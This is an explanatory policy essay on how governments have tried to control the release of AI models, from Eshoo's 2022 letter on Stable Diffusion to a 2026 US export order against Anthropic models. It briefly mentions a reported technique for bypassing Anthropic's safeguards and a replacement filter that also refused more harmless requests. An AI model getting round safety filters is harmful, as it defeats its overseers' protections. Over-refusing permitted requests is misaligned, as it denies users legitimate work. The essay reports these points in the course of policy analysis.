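On June 18 four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask for the order's legal and factual basis. Sam Liccardo, the Democrat who now holds Eshoo's former seat, led the group. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) lists the others as Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, and the Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the public-notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The fifth was whether other public models, "including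 open weight models", had the same ability and remained unrestricted.

Liccardo's group asked why the government had acted against a hosted model when open ones might be just as capable, which is a problem for any control on a single model. Eshoo's complaint was nearly the reverse. She wanted the government to act against an open model because a hosted one was run more carefully.

Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On June 26 he let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew all controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter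 that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious methods of bypassing its safeguards.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company.

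Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and that an "is informed" letter needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with voluntary testing, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

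Those tools worked on Anthropic within hours because it ran the models itself. A similar letter about Stable Diffusion in September 2022 would not have had that effect. BIS could in theory write to an American developer about to publish weights. The developer would reply that the publication exclusion allows posting them online, and nobody has tested that argument in court.

### Open weights after the order

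Five Democratic senators objected to the government's approach on different grounds. In an August 3 letter, they warned that sudden, secret limits on American models would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which no US official can switch off (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked for public standards and a law to base them on. Their point has some force, because restricting hosted models makes open weights more attractive, including to people with bad intentions.

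The White House was meanwhile finishing a framework for voluntary testing of powerful models before release, under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework applied only to closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempted open-weight models from US companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Nine days after the Journal's story, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models. It is not clear whether they have. Either way, the testing is voluntary and is about cybersecurity, so it would not cover an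 image generator like Stable Diffusion.

In a separate dispute over Chinese open models, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for what they said was distillation of American models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This is close to Eshoo's view of what Stability AI owed the public, but does not include the export controls she proposed.

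Export controls can still slow the development of a model, which requires scarce chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 follows that logic by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chips would have been a poor chokepoint for Stable Diffusion, which needed only 256 of them.

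In mid-August 2026, the publication exclusion still had special provisions for encryption and gun files but none for model weights. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, had asked lawmakers to protect access to open weights, citing lower costs for companies across the economy.

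## Replies to the letter and what changed afterwards

The White House is not known to have answered Eshoo publicly, so AI developers, researchers and writers continued the argument over her letter. Some answered her directly, while others treated Stable Diffusion as a test of whether developers should publish weights at all.

### Mostaque's case for open release

Emad Mostaque had a good opportunity to reply when he appeared on the podcast Hard Fork on October 21, 2022. The show's notes, The New York Times' *Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022), list Eshoo's press release as further reading, so the hosts clearly knew of her complaint. The remarks the notes and later writers quote from the interview don't mention her. They are part of the general case for open release he had been making since August.

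Part of Mostaque's case was about free speech. He called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", provided a few censorious technology companies did not control it. *Acceleration AI Ethics*, a paper by the Pace University philosopher Brusseau, quotes an example he gave on the podcast. Mostaque said that when a prompt does not specify a person's gender, a centralized developer picks one at random, so a request for a sumo wrestler can produce a woman. The example is trivial, but it shows that a company offering hosted access can change what millions of people get, and those people can't change it back. Mostaque's argument doesn't separate this kind of change from a refusal to generate fake nudes of a classmate, though someone can object to the first and want the second.

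The Taipei Times reported that he also thought fake images would spread whatever he did and that people would adjust. This is a reasonable answer to Eshoo's worry about disinformation, because a forged news photograph no longer deceives viewers who have stopped trusting photographs, though they may then distrust real ones too. It doesn't address the sexual fakes, which humiliate the person in them even when everyone knows they are fake.

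Mostaque had a large financial stake in the argument. Four days before the podcast, his company had announced $101 million in funding at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Fortune (2024) puts the typical startup's value at that stage at about $12 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin attended the launch party at a San Francisco museum, according to a blog's copy of Kevin Roose's Times article, *A Coming-Out Party for Stable Diffusion Image Generator and Generative A.I*. Clark, who was also there, called the $101 million "a whole lot of capital for a company commoditizing itself" in *Import AI 307* and described the plan as giving the weights away and selling services built on them.

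Emad Mostaque resigned as Stability AI's CEO in March 2024. NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’* repeats the reason he gave, while Fortune reports that investors had been trying to oust him for months. The company's troubles lend his view some support, since people who had downloaded the model could keep using it whether or not Stability AI survived.

### Khurana's rebuttal

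The Foundation for American Innovation published the most direct reply, by Ryan Khurana, on October 10, 2022. As disclosed in the post, Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a company in the generative AI industry that Eshoo wanted to restrain.

Khurana argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the government should punish people who use one to break the law instead of restricting the tool in advance. He wrote that nobody blames Photoshop or iMovie for what people make with them. He made an exception for tools built to cause harm. He also pointed to benefits that Eshoo barely mentioned. In under two months, developers had built many new products on Stability AI's hosted service, and others had used the open code to recreate many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost.

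Khurana did not address the problem that punishing people afterwards only works if someone can find them. Eshoo had raised this problem when she called the extent of misuse "unknowable". When the weights are public, a woman who finds a fake nude of herself on 4chan may never learn who made it.

His approach works better once images circulate. Anyone who sends or posts an image leaves traces with the service that carries it, which is how investigators found Steven Anderegg. Circulation also causes most of the harm to adults depicted in sexual fakes. The approach fails for images that people make and keep at home, which is a serious gap when the images show children.

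The punishment Khurana recommended also requires a law to enforce. Casper and colleagues wrote that autumn that only a few American states had made it a crime to share faked intimate images, so in much of the country that punishment did not yet exist. The lack of such laws was a better reason to pass them than any Khurana gave for leaving things alone.

Photoshop is an awkward example for him because Adobe built in a block on editing pictures of banknotes, to prevent counterfeiting. Users discussing Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face brought this up within weeks of his post, and one guessed that most open-source image editors have no such block. A company can put a narrow restriction into a general-purpose tool without ruining it, but the restriction works only while users can't easily remove it, which was Eshoo's point about the safety filter.

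Khurana was right that the First Amendment protects a great deal of offensive and pornographic material, including much of what Eshoo listed, but it doesn't protect all of it. His argument was about pictures, and it doesn't settle whether the government may stop someone from publishing model weights.

### An ethics of acceleration

In a paper written for a 2023 conference on computer ethics, Brusseau begins with Eshoo's letter and defends Stability AI on philosophical grounds. He misquotes her on an important point. In the text that Vote Smart reproduces, she urged officials to "investigate the possibility" of using export controls. Brusseau quotes her as urging the use of "established powers to control the release of unsafe AI models". He concludes that she wanted Stable Diffusion stopped, which may well be true but goes further than what she requested.

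Brusseau sets what he calls acceleration ethics against the cautious approach of European regulators and OpenAI, and gives it five parts:

- Not knowing what people will do with a model is a reason to release it.
- Innovation is valuable in itself, before anyone counts its effects.
- The remedy for harm from AI is more AI, developed faster.
- Users work out the rules through use, instead of a small group setting them beforehand.
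- Ethicists work alongside engineers and don't police them from outside.

Brusseau pasted Eshoo's letter into OpenAI's image generator and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's returned a picture of a puppy and a kitten with a warning that the request might break its content policy. Stable Diffusion produced a ghostly, meaningless image. OpenAI's filter refused a harmless political text, probably because of words like "pornography", though one trial proves little.

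The second part has the largest consequences because it moves the burden of proof. Under acceleration ethics, a developer releases first, and anyone who wants to stop the release must show why. OpenAI, by contrast, at first admitted only 400 users so that staff could review their pictures, and widened access as it became more confident. Brusseau says acceleration ethics doesn't make AI unstoppable, since good enough reasons can still halt it. That is true of a hosted model, but with open weights the reasons usually emerge after the release, when it is too late to halt it. The presumption in favour of release is therefore weakest for open releases, which Brusseau uses it to defend.

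His account of how users would set the rules has a similar flaw. He expects their choices to feed back into the model until it reflects what they want. But a downloaded model doesn't learn from the prompts people type into it, and its developer never sees them. OpenAI was much better placed to collect that feedback. The women in the fakes are also often not users, so they would have no say.

Brusseau cites two examples of using more AI as the remedy: a $200,000 prize that Stability AI offered for an open-source deepfake detector, and an MIT project that adds tiny changes to a photograph so that image generators can't easily edit it. He admits that both may fail in practice. Even a perfect detector would only show a victim's colleagues that the picture was fake.

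### A warning about more powerful models

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people concerned about AI risk write, Casper and colleagues shared Eshoo's low opinion of Stability AI's precautions, though they did not mention her letter. They were more worried about what would come next. OpenAI published its paper on DALL-E 2 in April, and Stable Diffusion's weights were released in August, less than five months later. Casper and colleagues reasoned that if others could copy a carefully guarded image generator that quickly, the same might happen with something much more dangerous.

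They wanted developers to build systems with narrower abilities, limit access to them, and publish a full account of their drawbacks and benefits before release. They also thought regulators should concentrate on the companies that first develop a technology, because these are fewer and larger than the ones that copy it. On that view, Eshoo had picked the wrong company, since the originator was OpenAI, whose restrictions she held up as the model. In the comments, one author added that they were not calling for government bans.

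The post gave a thin account of the benefits of image generators, finding little value in them beyond entertainment. One commenter replied that someone in the 1910s could have dismissed film in the same way. Another pointed out that voyeurs use cameras, yet nobody regulates cameras to prevent sex crimes. But a voyeur has to get a camera near the victim, while someone with Stable Diffusion needs only a few photographs from social media. A fairer complaint was that the post never estimated how many people the new models had harmed. The reply cited a 2019 count of about 15,000 deepfakes online, which shows that the problem was already large but doesn't measure how much risk a model released three years later added.

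### The "culture war"

Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its models, saw the letter as a sign of "another" AI culture war. The dispute was between researchers who wanted to release models gradually through hosted access, with controls, and those who preferred "a more libertarian approach" and published the weights. Clark thought both sides could claim to make people safer, since controlled access could prevent foreseeable harms and open release could get the public used to the technology early. He worried that money would harden their positions.

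In *The coming AI 'culture war'*, Law (2023) made the same point as Clark in much the same words and called for a middle ground that took more account of the people using the models. Given the overlap, the column is better read as repeating Clark's observation than as making an independent one.

Stability AI and OpenAI both released some products more openly than others. Stability AI blocked prompts on its own website while publishing Stable Diffusion's weights. OpenAI, considered the leader of the cautious side, published its speech-recognition model Whisper for anyone to download in September 2022, and Clark covered it in the same issue of the newsletter as Eshoo's letter. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the idea that AI is either open or closed a "flawed premise" inherited from open-source software.

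### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

Stability AI became more cautious that autumn, and on October 20 this led to a dispute with its partner Runway, the video company where Patrick Esser worked. Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion thread, Hugging Face staff member julien-c reported that Stability AI had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI soon withdrew the request.

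Stability AI probably had a weak case against Runway's release of version 1.5. Runway had built it by training earlier versions further, and the licence for those versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to modify and distribute them. Because Stability AI had helped release them on those terms, it could not easily control when the next version came out.

No known statement by Stability AI names Eshoo's letter as the reason it delayed Stable Diffusion version 1.5. One angry user in the thread blamed her, writing "so this is all because of california congresswoman eshoo", but this was a guess. In a blog post that day, Daniel Jeffries, then the company's chief information officer, wrote that it had held back version 1.5 partly because regulators and the public wanted it to do more about safety. Eshoo was a legislator, not a regulator, but her letter was the most prominent official complaint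 at the time, and Jeffries may well have had it in mind.

Stability AI claimed version 1.5 as its property in 2022. But after Stanford researchers reported child abuse images in the training data, a company spokesperson stressed that Stability AI had neither released nor maintained that version, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. According to the same report, the company had paid for the computing power to train it.

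Stability AI itself released version 2.0 in late November 2022. It made larger and better pictures, but the company had filtered sexual images out of the training data, which made pornography much harder to generate. Mostaque gave child safety as the reason. Users also found it harder to generate images of celebrities or imitate living artists such as Greg Rutkowski. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reports Mostaque saying that this came from a change in how the model processed text, and that the company had not removed the artists from its data. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits played a part, but did not mention Eshoo.

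Many users called the changes censorship. Some had warned in the October thread that a model needs training on nudes to draw clothed bodies properly, just as art students do. Another user's objection, that restrictions on new versions would lead fewer people to upgrade, has held up better. In December 2023, Stanford's researchers still described an older version as the most popular model for explicit imagery. The filtering was the most useful precaution Stability AI took, but it did not affect copies already in circulation.

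### From Stability AI to Meta

In a May 2023 paper for a Senate subcommittee, Stability AI (2023) argued that open models let outsiders check for dangers, let hospitals and banks adapt a model without sending private data to its developer, and keep a few firms from controlling the technology. The later search of Stable Diffusion's published training data supports the argument about outside checks, although the findings were probably unwelcome to the company.

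Two of the safeguards Stability AI described, labels marking pictures as AI-generated and checks on what users produced, worked only on its hosted services. The filtering of training data applied only to versions it had developed alone. In the paper, the company also conceded that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", and suggested that cloud companies might report very large training runs to the government. It did not mention Eshoo but asked for public computing power for researchers, similar to the research cloud she had championed.

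Three weeks later the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta had offered the model's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days someone had put them on a file-sharing network. In the issue on Eshoo's letter, Clark had predicted that capable language models would soon be available to download too, because training a model as good as GPT-3 by then cost about as much as training Stable Diffusion.

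*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces the senators' letter to Meta in full. They cited Stable Diffusion as proof that people would abuse open models, and some of their language resembles Eshoo's. They wrote that Meta "should have known" that the weights would spread and had acted without much "discernable forethought". They also wrote that 96% of the pornographic fakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion featured women, which looks like a garbled version of an older estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic.

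Otherwise the senators' letter was better than Eshoo's. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and stop big companies from dominating the field, and that people had also misused ChatGPT, although OpenAI kept its weights private. They argued for hosted access only on the grounds that a developer could, "at least at this stage", update and control such a model more effectively. They proposed no export controls. They sent nine questions, including what risks Meta had assessed beforehand and whether it had considered giving researchers hosted access instead. Eshoo had accused Stability AI of carelessness without saying what a careful developer would have done, and the senators' questions come close to listing those steps.

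### Eshoo and SB 1047

In August 2024 Eshoo signed a letter that seems to take the opposite position on openness. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse. Lofgren and Eshoo asked the speaker of the state assembly, Robert Rivas, not to pass it. They argued that it would push developers to keep their weights private, when openness was "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems", and that it would help large companies and hurt small ones.

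Much of this fits what she wrote in 2022, when she already called herself an advocate of democratizing access to AI. The 2024 letter acknowledged that people abuse open models, and it criticized the bill for addressing speculative dangers while neglecting demonstrable ones such as "scams or nonconsensual pornography". Pornography of real people was the best-documented harm in her complaint about Stable Diffusion. SB 1047 would not have covered Stable Diffusion, because it applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. She and Lofgren also supported the bill's plan for public computing power, and they wanted the federal government to make the rules, as she had in 2022.

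In 2022 Eshoo complained that open release made misuse impossible to measure, and in 2024 she praised openness for making models easier to examine. Both statements about transparency are true, because anyone can inspect a model with open weights without being able to see what its users do with it.

Eshoo's later argument about borders is harder to reconcile with her 2022 letter. She and Lofgren argued that a California limit on open release would achieve little, because a developer could publish the same model in another state and Californians would download it. The same objection applies to American export controls on a model that a German research group helped to build and a British company promoted. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's former head of public policy, made a similar argument about the whole country, telling Lawfare that China and others will fill the gap if the United States cuts off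 its open technology. Eshoo apparently never explained why the argument she made about California didn't also defeat her own proposal of two years earlier.

Her view of how to address catastrophic risks had also shifted. In October 2022 she had asked the White House to act on AI models that could help design lethal molecules. The 2024 letter recommended controlling the physical tools needed to make such weapons, and it treated limits on publishing models as largely useless for that purpose. The letter may reflect Lofgren's views more than Eshoo's, because Lofgren's committee staff did much of the analysis behind it.

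In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047, Gandhi found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was trying to act. Gandhi was answering an earlier letter that Eshoo and seven other House Democrats had sent to Governor Gavin Newsom, but the criticism applies to both letters. In 2022, Eshoo had asked the executive branch what new powers it needed so that she could consider writing a bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and when Eshoo left Congress the following January, there was still no federal law on the release of model weights.
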